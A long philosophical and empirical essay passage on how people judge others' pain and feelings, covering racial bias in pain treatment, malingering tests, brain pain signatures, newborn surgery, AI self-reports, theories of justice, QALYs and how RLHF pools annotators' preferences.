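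Differences in scale use are a less convincing explanation when the same profession treats two groups of patients differently. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47 per cent of Black patients and 33.5 per cent of other patients. In another study it cites, emergency departments gave painkillers to 57 per cent of Black patients with broken limbs and 74 per cent of white ones, although both groups reported similar pain.

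To investigate why, Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and junior doctors to read about two invented patients, one Black and one white. One patient had a broken ankle and the other a kidney stone, and the researchers varied which patient had which. The participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended treatment. They also judged 11 false statements about race and biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin. About half called at least one of these possibly, probably or definitely true.

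Participants who endorsed more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient. Those who endorsed few or none rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations were equally good for both patients. The study is therefore evidence of a link between false beliefs and bias, but it doesn't show that these trainees as a group underrated Black patients' pain. Because it used written cases, it also can't show how participants would treat patients in person.

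Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* that Black and white Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than white people. They attributed this assumption more to beliefs about status and hardship than to race itself. If people think that hardship toughens the body, they will tend to underestimate the pain of those who have endured the most hardship.

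### Tests for feigned symptoms

*Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* cites estimates that 10 to 30 per cent of people feign symptoms in criminal cases and in claims for injury or disability. It also describes a study in which six actors faked post-traumatic stress disorder at a clinic. The clinicians didn't notice them at first. After being warned that some patients were faking, they correctly identified half of the actors but also labelled 57 per cent of the genuine patients as fakes. With only six actors, these figures are rough, but if clinicians suspected genuine patients at least as often as actors, their suspicion was not evidence of faking.

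Questionnaires are better at detecting feigned symptoms. The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology has 75 true-or-false questions, many about bizarre symptoms that people with real illnesses rarely have. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* reports that the inventory detects about 91 per cent of people who feign symptoms and correctly identifies about 65 per cent of those who don't as genuine.

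Suppose 1,000 people apply for a disability benefit and 200 of them are feigning.

| | Feigning | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 182 | 280 | 61% |
| Pass the test | 18 | 520 | 97% |

Most of the people who fail the test are genuine, because genuine applicants far outnumber false ones. With the 25 per cent threshold from the earlier table, officials should accept claims whether applicants pass or fail, so giving the test on its own is pointless. The test becomes useful if the threshold is between 61 and 97 per cent, for example because the benefit is so expensive that paying it wrongly would deprive other people of treatment.

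Even these figures may be optimistic. Researchers often validate such tests on volunteers told to fake, because then they know who is lying. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* warns that this questionnaire's accuracy in more authentic settings is largely unknown. Real claimants have more to gain than these volunteers, and some have lawyers to coach them.

The Test of Memory Malingering relies on memory questions having right answers. It is so easy that people with real memory problems usually pass, so a very low score is suspicious. In a small study, *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, the test caught 16 of 20 people whom the researchers had told to fake memory problems and flagged none of the honest participants. But eight of the fakers guessed its purpose, and a better-prepared liar might use that knowledge to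 beat it. Nobody can build an equivalent test for a sore back, because there is no correct score for how much it hurts. Someone who exaggerates may also be in real pain, so failing a test of honesty doesn't show that a person feels nothing.

### A brain signature of pain

A reliable scan for pain would make this guesswork unnecessary. In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues applied heat to the forearms of 20 healthy volunteers in a brain scanner. They then used machine learning to find the pattern of brain activity that best predicted the volunteers' pain ratings. When they tested the method on volunteers whose data had not been used to train it, its predictions were off by about one point on average on a nine-point scale.

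In 33 new volunteers, the pattern correctly classified 93 per cent of the painful heat conditions and 93 per cent of the harmless warm ones. It responded much more strongly to heat than to a photograph of a former partner who had recently rejected the volunteer. The powerful opioid remifentanil reduced the response by 53 per cent. In the first two studies, when the researchers compared two scans of the same person, one taken during pain and one during warmth, the pattern correctly identified the painful one every time.

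Wager and colleagues could establish that the pattern indicated pain only by checking it against what the volunteers said, so it is hard to use the pattern to dispute what someone says about their pain. Suppose Ann reports 8 out of 10 and her scan matches a 3. She may be lying, or her brain may produce pain in a way that the volunteers' brains did not.

The scan can still be some evidence against a dishonest claim of pain, because the volunteers whose reports it was matched to had no reason to lie. But this works only if the claimant resembles the volunteers, and a person with long-term back pain may not resemble healthy people with a hot plate on their arm. Wager and colleagues said their method was not ready for clinical use and could never rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain.

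Later tests give more reasons for caution. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied the signature to 18 studies, including some on mechanical and rectal pain, and found a sensitivity of 73 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. If the scan were as accurate in hospitals as in these experiments, a negative result would lower a 70 per cent probability that a patient's claim is true to about 41 per cent, still far above the 9 per cent threshold for a single dose of a painkiller.

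The signature seems least useful for comparing pain between people. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* tested whether people who reported more pain from the same heat or cold also showed more brain activity, and found no such link, even with the signature. Those people may have felt more pain that the scans didn't detect, or everyone may have felt much the same pain and used the scale differently. These two possibilities can't be distinguished from the scans.

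Different signs of pain can also conflict. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that earlier brain signatures of pain could not predict how much people grimaced, so the researchers derived a separate signature for facial expressions. It overlapped very little with the signatures for pain ratings. An observer who doubts a claim because the person's face looks calm may be judging a different part of the response from the one the person is rating.

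### Surgery on newborns

Newborn babies can't report pain, and for a long time doctors took this as a reason to doubt that they felt it. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces this view through child psychology and paediatrics from 1890 to 1950. *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988) describes the reasoning behind it: pain was subjective by definition, babies' reactions to it seemed to be reflexes that didn't involve the cortex, and babies supposedly couldn't interpret pain as adults do because they wouldn't remember it. The last argument confuses feeling pain with remembering it.

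*Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report on operations to close a blood vessel near the heart, which found that 77 per cent of the newborns had received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant stops a baby from moving but does not relieve pain, so it removed signs that might have made the surgeon stop. The signs could be faint even without the drug. The anaesthetist Kanwaljeet Anand told the Los Angeles Times in 1987 that premature babies may be too weak to cry or flinch, and that a tube in the throat can silence those who do cry.

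Not all doctors who withheld pain relief from babies denied that babies felt pain. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, notes that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the dangers of opiates rather than evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. They feared the drugs would depress a newborn's heart and lungs, according to Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain*. A doctor can be fairly sure that a baby is in pain and still withhold a treatment that they think might kill the baby.

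In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), Anand and colleagues tested one of these drugs. All 16 babies received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and a random half also received the opioid fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones for up to a day after the operation, needed more help with breathing and had more complications. In a second trial, of 36 newborns, the anaesthetic halothane also reduced the hormonal response.

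Stress hormones don't prove that a baby feels pain, since surgery can raise them in unconscious adults too. But the fentanyl trial weakened the case against treatment whether or not babies feel pain. If the drug makes babies safer, *F* is zero or less, and doctors should give it however unlikely they think the pain is. The trial included only 16 babies, so it could not settle how safe fentanyl was in general, but it showed that withholding the drug had its own dangers.

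Anand and the anaesthetist Paul Hickey also reviewed the biological evidence in 1987. They noted that newborns have at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per area of skin as adults, and that the pathways carrying pain signals to the thalamus, a relay station in the brain, have their insulating coating by about the 30th week of pregnancy. This is an argument from shared biology, like the argument that similar injuries hurt Ann and Ben to a similar degree. *New techniques, new challenges* applies the same reasoning to putting a breathing tube into a baby's windpipe. Babies can't say what that is like, but an adult who had it done while awake described a feeling of suffocation.

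A parent's testimony helped to change practice. Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey died after surgeons operated on his heart without anaesthesia, and *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) credits her with making people aware of how little pain relief babies received.

The fear of giving babies drugs had some basis. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the plan for a British trial, reports that babies in intensive care undergo about ten painful procedures a day and receive pain relief less than a quarter of the time. The researchers later stopped the trial early because morphine caused breathing problems and there was no sign that it reduced the pain. A doctor who believes a baby is in pain may still not know which drug is worth its risks.

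AI systems present the opposite difficulty, since they can describe pain fluently but lack the nerves that make it reasonable to infer a baby's pain from an adult's. A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Developers then train it in how to talk about itself. Both its claims to have feelings and its denials are therefore weak evidence. Some of its reports may still depend on what is happening inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, inserted patterns representing particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model can sometimes report on its own states, but not that it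 feels them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15 to 20 per cent, but it could have learned such an estimate from people's debates about the question.

### Trust, prejudice and false claims

Philosophers call the special weight of people's statements about their own minds *first-person authority*. If Ann sincerely says that she is in agony, it is hard to see how Ben could know better. This authority makes it hard to argue that someone is mistaken about their own pain, but they could still be lying about it. People also sometimes claim this authority on matters outside their own minds. An employee can speak with authority about feeling hurt by a joke, but not about whether the colleague who told it meant to hurt them or deserves to be fired. A manager can therefore fully accept that the employee was hurt and still refuse to fire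 the colleague.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that disbelieving people can wrong them. She calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Her central example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which convicts Tom Robinson because it won't take a Black man's word against a white woman's. Patients who receive fewer painkillers than others who report the same pain may suffer this injustice too. However, a doctor who wrongly thinks that Black people have thicker skin may undertreat a Black patient's pain without doubting the patient's honesty.

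Fricker asks hearers to notice when prejudice may have lowered their estimate of a speaker's credibility and to raise it by enough to compensate, but she doesn't conclude that they should believe everyone. This adjustment corrects *p* without changing the threshold *p* must reach. The philosopher José Medina adds that giving some people too much credibility can also be unjust, because we judge speakers partly by comparison with one another. Hoffman and colleagues' results with medical trainees fit his point well. Trainees who held more false beliefs rated the white patient's pain higher than other trainees did, but rated the Black patient's pain about the same.

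The main worry about deference is that it rewards whoever claims most. In 2021 the psychologist Ekin Ok and colleagues reported that people were more willing to help someone who presented themselves as both a victim and a good person. Those who often presented themselves this way tended to score higher on measures of manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They were also more likely to lie to earn a bonus and to exaggerate how badly a colleague had treated them. These are average differences, so they are little help in judging whether a particular claim is true, and many honest victims also say that they are victims. But they suggest that some people will take advantage of a rule of accepting every claim.

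Suspicion also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If a doctor subtracts two points from every pain rating, an honest patient with a pain of 6 has to say 8 to get the right treatment.

How much false claims matter depends on the threshold. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients who ask for a single dose of a painkiller are in severe pain. The hospital should treat them all, and should continue to do so unless the number of false requests rises from 70 to more than 300. Suppose instead that 95 of every 100 employees who want a colleague dismissed are telling the truth about how much they were hurt, and that the colleague was at fault whenever the claim is true. With a threshold of 90 per cent, six more false claims would make automatic dismissal the wrong policy.

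## Replacing feelings with standards anyone can check

A housing office that gives priority to families without running water can send someone to try the taps, so it doesn't have to decide whether to believe the families. Some philosophers think that public decisions should generally work like this and leave feelings out altogether. They can accept that feelings matter and still think that how strongly someone feels is the wrong basis for deciding what other people owe them.

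### Urgency and strength of preference

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) calls a standard for comparing people's gains and losses *subjective* if it depends only on their preferences, and *objective* otherwise. He argues that subjective standards give the wrong answers about which claims are urgent. Some proposals for AI systems borrow his distinction between subjective and objective standards.

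Scanlon's example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose the monument is worth 90 points to him and the food 60, and helping with either would require the same from strangers. If strength of preference decided the matter, they should help with the monument first, even ahead of food for a hungry neighbour who also rates food at 60. Scanlon thinks food has the stronger claim, although the man disagrees. The man may have some claim to help with the monument, but it doesn't grow in proportion to his devotion.

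Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, sees nothing very odd in the man asking for a public subsidy for his monument. If everyone should be equally able to worship, and his form of worship is expensive, perhaps others should help pay for it. But this argument appeals to equal freedom of worship, not to how badly he wants the monument, so it doesn't defend the subjective standard.

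Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is urgent because it is the kind of thing people owe one another, its urgency can't explain why they owe it. He suggests that urgent interests are ones everybody has, while interests that people may or may not develop are less important. He raises religion as a possible exception, since many people have none, yet believers have an urgent claim to practise theirs without interference. He answers that religion "or something like it" has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen asks how these other things resemble religion. If they resemble it only in mattering as much to the person, the standard depends on strength of preference again.

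### Primary goods

John Rawls proposed counting *primary goods*, the things that every rational person is presumed to want: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Equal basic liberties come first in his theory. Society then identifies the worst off by an index of primary goods, without asking how anyone feels.

This reduces all three difficulties. We can measure income in pounds, Ben's pound is the same amount of money as Ann's, and officials can check a payslip. Some parts of the list, such as the social bases of self-respect, are harder to check because no document like a payslip records them. The index also has to specify how much income makes up for a lost opportunity.

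The residents could follow Rawls's approach by dividing time in the spare room instead of rating its uses. Each would have it for a third of the evenings, so Ann could sit in silence on her evenings and Ben could drum on his. Nobody would gain by exaggerating, and it wouldn't matter how much feeling one of Ben's points stood for. But if the original ratings are comparable, and having a use for a third of the time is worth a third of its rating, the total is only 132 points, compared with 170 for a permanent music room. The residents would have no way of noticing the 38-point loss, because the rule doesn't measure feelings.

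A more serious loss comes from ignoring differences in what people need. Suppose Ann and Cara each have £25,000 a year, but Ann uses a wheelchair and spends £6,000 on it and on taxis. She has less left for everything else, yet an index of primary goods rates them as equally well off. Sen (1979) objected in *Equality of What?* that the same goods do more for some people than for others. Rawls had warned that hard cases can distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answered that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, work and even body size.

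### Capabilities

Sen proposed looking at what goods enable people to do. *Basic capabilities* include being able to move about, get enough to eat, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. They lie between goods and feelings. Ann's wheelchair is a good, being able to reach the shops is a capability, and enjoying the trip is a feeling.

An assessor can give Ann and Cara the same test by watching whether each gets through the door of a shop. The result doesn't depend on how either of them uses a rating scale. Capabilities therefore deal with Sen's objection to primary goods while keeping most of their practical advantages. But when one person can walk but not read and another can read but not walk, there is no natural unit for adding up the two abilities. Sen accepted that any index would need "established conventions of relative importance", and that these would differ between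 cultures.

Cohen objects that goods also do things for people that have little to do with ability. A vaccine, for example, protects a baby who does nothing with it. A record of what people can do also shows no difference between two people who can climb the stairs, even if one is in agony at every step. Sen wanted to stop feelings from being the only thing that counts, but he didn't want to exclude them completely. He thought it hard to justify the claim that a person's interests have nothing directly to do with happiness.

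### Expensive tastes

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for ignoring feelings, which would apply even if we could measure them perfectly. He imagined a man called Louis who has schooled himself to need plovers' eggs and ancient claret before he can be as satisfied as other people. The argument runs:

1. If society aims to make people feel equally good, it must give more money to those who need more to reach the same level.
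2. Some people need more only because they have deliberately cultivated expensive tastes.
3. Nobody else should have to pay for a taste that someone has deliberately cultivated.
4. Therefore society should not aim to make people feel equally good.

Louis and Ann have £100 to share. If he gets as much pleasure from a £90 dinner as she gets from a £10 one, giving them equal pleasure means giving him £90 and her £10. This seems unfair to Ann, but it is a problem only for people who want to equalise feelings. Someone who wants the highest total pleasure will usually give the money to Ann, because she gets more pleasure from it than Louis does.

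Cohen thinks the argument shows even less than that. He agrees that others shouldn't pay for Louis's dinners, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. In another example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing and can't help it, so his life is much less pleasant than Fred's. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. Dworkin would not, since Paul has the same resources as Fred and could afford to fish, though he makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have. On this point Cohen's view seems fairer, because Paul didn't cause his disadvantage.

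But it is much harder to apply, because an official would have to find out how Paul came to love photography as well as how strongly he loves it. Perhaps Ben fell in love with drumming because his brother left a kit in the garage, and then kept at it for years knowing what it would cost him. Cohen accepts that separating choice from luck may raise the problem of free will, though he thinks it helps that choice is a matter of degree. Officials who use primary goods don't need to make this inquiry, because everyone is left to take responsibility for their own tastes.

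Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, also points out that people disagree about how much enjoyment matters. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one will give up far more pleasure for it. Making them equal in enjoyment could make them unequal in something they value much more. This objection is to counting only feelings, so it gives no reason to ignore a feeling such as severe pain, which almost everyone wants to avoid.

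### Adaptation to deprivation

A person can also need too little to be satisfied. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. His argument has this form:

1. People who suffer long deprivation may come to mind it less.
2. If public decisions depended only on feelings, their deprivation would then count for less.
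3. Their claim to relief doesn't shrink just because they mind less.
4. Therefore public decisions should not depend only on feelings.

In 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster described a related process, which he called "sour grapes" after the fable. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster thought people do this unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*.

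Feelings and preferences don't always adapt together. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of women's lot. She later left, and now helps other women report abuse to the police. Before she left, asking whether she was in pain might have revealed her situation better than asking what she wanted to change. Her case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against relying on feelings.

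When the feelings themselves fade, the argument depends on the premise that the claim to relief doesn't shrink. Someone who thinks well-being consists only in feelings will reject that premise and say that a deprivation nobody minds is less urgent than one that causes misery. They can still want to end the deprivation if the contented worker would be happier with more food and rest. But if relief would bring no extra happiness, they have to say there is nothing to gain from it. Most people would probably side with Sen in that case.

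Even so, it is risky to decide that other people are content only because they have adapted. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns discusses how the philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences. Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in better ones. Anyone who applies this definition needs an idea of flourishing that doesn't come from the person's own preferences, and may get it wrong. Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in another culture.

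Evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is. Tania Burchardt found that the aspirations of young people in a British study depended on their social and economic background, and that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in education did so. David Clark reviewed research on poorer countries and found only limited support for the claim that deprived people adapt.

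### How disabled people rate their lives

Philosophers often use disability to illustrate adaptation, and many disabled people do rate their lives highly. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 people who had serious and lasting disabilities. Of these, 54 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their well-being, 47 were happy and 18 unhappy. But only about half of those invited replied, and the unhappiest may have been the least likely to reply.

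Outsiders tend to expect patients to feel much worse than they do. Jason Riis and colleagues asked 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people to record their moods repeatedly over a week, and found little difference between the groups. The healthy participants had greatly underestimated the patients' moods. Because people recorded their moods at the time, faulty memory can't explain the result.

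Studies that follow the same people over time have less encouraging results. Richard Lucas used large German and British surveys to compare people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. It fell substantially and, on average, recovered little in the following years. This is compatible with the other findings, because people can be satisfied with life but less satisfied than they were before. But it counts against the idea that people get used to anything, and it means measures of feeling don't always hide the loss that worried Sen.

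Disabled people may rate their lives highly because they have good lives that healthy people are bad at imagining, because their feelings have adapted, or because they now use the scale differently, so that a 7 stands for less than it did before. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in 2009 to treating their satisfaction as an adaptive preference. Someone who dismisses it on the grounds that disability makes life worse is assuming the point in dispute.

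Even people who have had a condition and recovered from it can't settle how bad it is. Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their lives they would give up to avoid having a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body. Former patients would give up more than current patients, and about as much as people who had never had one. Either former patients remembered it as worse than it was, or current patients had adapted to it.

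People living with a condition have the best evidence of what it is like, and healthy people have a poor record of guessing. But a wheelchair user who is happy still has a claim to a wheelchair. Cohen's example is Tiny Tim, who is very happy because of his sunny disposition. Cohen says egalitarians would give Tim a wheelchair without first checking how miserable he was. We can accept this without supposing that Tim is wrong about his own happiness.

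### Quality-adjusted life years

Many health services use the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, to compare treatments as different as a drug that relieves pain and an operation that prolongs life. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in worse health usually counts as something in between. Some health states get negative weights because people consider them worse than death. A treatment's value is the number of years it adds or improves, multiplied by the change in weight.

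The weights usually come from stated preferences. In a *time trade-off*, researchers ask people to imagine living for ten years with a condition and then dying, and to say how many years in full health would be equally good. Someone who answers eight years gives the condition a weight of 0.8. Another method uses lotteries, much as we did to find the utility of Cara's quiet room.

If a drug raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for 20 years, it produces 20 × 0.2 = 4 QALYs. An operation that gives another patient five more years at 0.7 produces 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. If the two cost the same, the health service should choose the drug.

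The choice of whose preferences to use can have large effects. Suppose the general public gives life with paralysed legs a weight of 0.6, people with paralysed legs give it 0.9, and every patient has 20 years left to live if treated. These weights are invented, but people with a condition usually do rate life with it higher than the general public does.

| Treatment | QALYs with the public's weight | QALYs with the patients' weight |
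|---|---|---|
| Saving the life of someone who isn't paralysed | 20 | 20 |
| Saving the life of someone who is paralysed | 12 | 18 |
| Curing someone's paralysis | 8 | 2 |

Using the public's weight makes a paralysed person's life count as much less valuable to save. In 1992 the American government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing publicly funded health care, partly because its rankings drew on a public survey that might reflect prejudice about life with a disability. Using the patients' weight nearly removes this disadvantage, but it also makes a cure for paralysis worth very little. No weight avoids both problems, because counting paralysed and non-paralysed people's lives equally requires a weight of 1, which makes a cure worth nothing.

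Health services can avoid the dilemma by changing the rule. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses treatments, also reports a measure that counts added years of life equally, however ill or disabled the patient is. Treating those years equally is a moral decision about whose years should count, which no one could have made by surveying people's preferences.

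Assuming that a year of full health is worth 1 to everybody introduces a comparison between people. Suppose such a year contains 100 units of good feeling for Ann and 50 for Ben, and that migraines would take 20 units a year from either of them. If each of them values a shorter healthy life and a longer life with migraines equally when both contain the same total feeling, Ann gives a year with migraines a weight of 80/100 = 0.8 and Ben gives it 30/50 = 0.6. Relieving Ben's migraines for a year then seems to do twice as much good as relieving Ann's, although each would gain the same 20 units of feeling.

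Health services normally apply an average weight to everyone, so Ann and Ben would both get 0.7. This treats their migraines the same, but it still values a healthy year equally for both, though Ann's contains twice as much good feeling. Using full health and death as agreed reference states may be fair, but it doesn't show that people have equal amounts to enjoy.

### Ranking losses without feelings

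A public standard still needs a reason to treat one loss as worse than another, and that reason often refers to how the loss feels. The EQ-5D, a questionnaire that health services use to calculate QALYs, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The last two of these five are feelings, and patients have to report them. The British weights that Paul Dolan published in 1997 came from time trade-offs with about 3,000 members of the public. Respondents judged life in extreme pain, weighted at 0.264, to be worse than life confined to bed, weighted at 0.336, with no other problem in either case.

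Cohen imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain, and Cohen thinks an egalitarian should provide it, though the man lacks neither strength nor movement. A supporter of capabilities could add "being able to move without pain" to the list. Cohen expects a similar response from people who would equalise resources, and replies that it only rewords a concern for how people feel. He likewise argues that part of the reason to help poor people in Britain with their electricity bills in winter is that being cold is unpleasant, whatever it stops them doing.

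Some rankings don't depend on feelings. A person who never felt hungry would still need food, and someone with a painless tumour needs treatment before someone with a painful but harmless bruise. Taking away people's right to vote wrongs them even if they don't mind. Objective standards work best in cases like these, where the harm is easy to identify but people may not feel it. They also let officials act on a rule without measuring each person's distress.

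Somebody still has to choose the rule, and that involves comparing feelings. If the residents ban drumming whenever a housemate has a migraine, they no longer have to weigh Ann's pain against Ben's pleasure each evening. But they made a rule for migraines, rather than for music a housemate finds dull, mainly because migraines hurt much more. They also still depend on Ann to tell them when she has one.

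## What AI training does with strength of feeling

Ann, Ben and Cara at least know whose ratings are whose. Companies that train AI chatbots on people's judgements usually have less information. They show people two replies at a time and record which one each person prefers, without requiring them to say how much better it is. They then pool the answers without names.

The standard training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile conflicting preferences. But the trained system has to behave in some way, so training settles people's disagreements whether or not anyone has thought about how it should. Utility here represents people's preferences rather than their feelings.

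### From choices to one score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write passable replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual steps:

1. The language model writes two replies to the same prompt.
2. An annotator, meaning a person whose judgements developers use for training, picks the better one.
3. Developers pool many such choices and fit a *reward model*, a program that gives every reply a score, so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible.
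4. Developers train the language model to write replies with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

To turn scores into predictions, developers normally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>)

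Equal scores give each reply a 50 per cent chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 3 to 95 per cent and a lead of 10 to 99.995 per cent. If the reply that an annotator picked leads by *d*, the reward model's penalty is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), which is 0.13 if the reply leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Fitting the reward model minimises the sum of these penalties.

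The last step trains the language model to maximise its average score minus λ times its drift, where λ sets how heavily drift counts. Perfect training would multiply each reply's old probability by *e*<sup>*r*/λ</sup>, where *r* is the reply's score, and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1. If λ is 1, the trained model writes the better-scoring reply 73 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.1, the same lead makes it write that reply almost every time.

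The third step turns people's disagreements into a single score. If 70 of 100 annotators pick A and 30 pick B, the best fit scores A 0.85 higher than B, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. The fit would be the same if all 100 annotators thought A slightly better and each had a 30 per cent chance of picking B by mistake. The formula therefore treats a minority's firm preference as occasional error by everyone. Some developers replace the annotators' choices with the majority's verdict before fitting, which discards even the 70–30 split.

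Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but doesn't reach the reward model. They imagine a chatbot advising American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off, so they prefer other advice to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

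### Why the scores follow a voting rule

Under ideal conditions, the reward model's scores rank replies by their *Borda score*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the reply to a randomly drawn alternative. The conditions are that developers have unlimited comparisons and draw both replies in each pair at random from the same pool, and that the reward model can give each reply any score. The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in 18th-century France. The residents used this rule when they gave each option two points for a first place and one for a second.

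Raising one reply's score slightly improves the fit wherever the reply wins more often than its score predicts, and worsens it wherever the reply wins less often. At the best fit these effects cancel out, so the reply's predicted win rate against a random alternative equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda score. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as the Borda scores.

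Ernst Zermelo found the central equation in the 1920s, while working out how to rate players in tournaments. Siththaranjan and his co-authors restated the result for RLHF and worked out its consequences when annotators differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result also holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model.

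Real reward models use the same internal settings to score every reply, so they cannot set each score independently, and this can make matters worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which scores replies by adding up weighted features, can score a reply below one that every annotator likes less, something the Borda rule never does.

Borda scores depend on which alternatives are in the pool, so they violate Arrow's independence condition. Suppose the residents are the annotators, the replies propose uses for the spare room, and each resident always picks the option they rate higher. The workshop wins 58 per cent of its comparisons, the quiet room 50 per cent and music 42 per cent. Now suppose the pool contains three replies that propose a music room in slightly different words. The quiet room does well against music, so it rises to 58 per cent and overtakes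 the workshop, which falls to 54 per cent. Language models produce many rewordings of the same answer, so this problem is likely in practice.

A small change in the pool of replies can change their ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators give three replies utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has the highest average utility, 5. It ranks above the first if the third reply makes up 2 per cent of the pool, but below the first if the third makes up 4 per cent. More data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons.

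### What win rates leave out

Suppose Dan has moved in, and the four housemates compare two replies, A and B. Ben's utility is 10 higher for A than for B, while everyone else's is 0.69 lower. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each person's utilities in place of the scores.

| | Gain from A instead of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 99.995% |
| Ann | −0.69 | 33% |
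| Cara | −0.69 | 33% |
| Dan | −0.69 | 33% |
| All four | Total of about +7.9 | Average of 50% |

If all four were indifferent between the replies, A would also win half the time, but the total gain would be 0. A developer who sees only the pooled choices can't tell these groups apart. (A loss slightly larger than 0.69 makes the match exact.)

The two cases look alike because the formula flattens out as the difference in utility grows. Near zero, a small difference noticeably changes how often someone picks a reply. But Ben already picks A almost every time, so even if his gain rose from 10 to 100, the group's average would rise by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. His three housemates can offset his choices with mild preferences the other way, even though their combined loss is smaller than his gain.

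Halpern and colleagues explain that unless the chance of picking a reply rises linearly with its advantage in utility, groups with different total utilities can produce identical win rates. Those win rates therefore can't reliably identify the reply with the highest total utility, even when there are only two replies and the developer knows the win rates perfectly.

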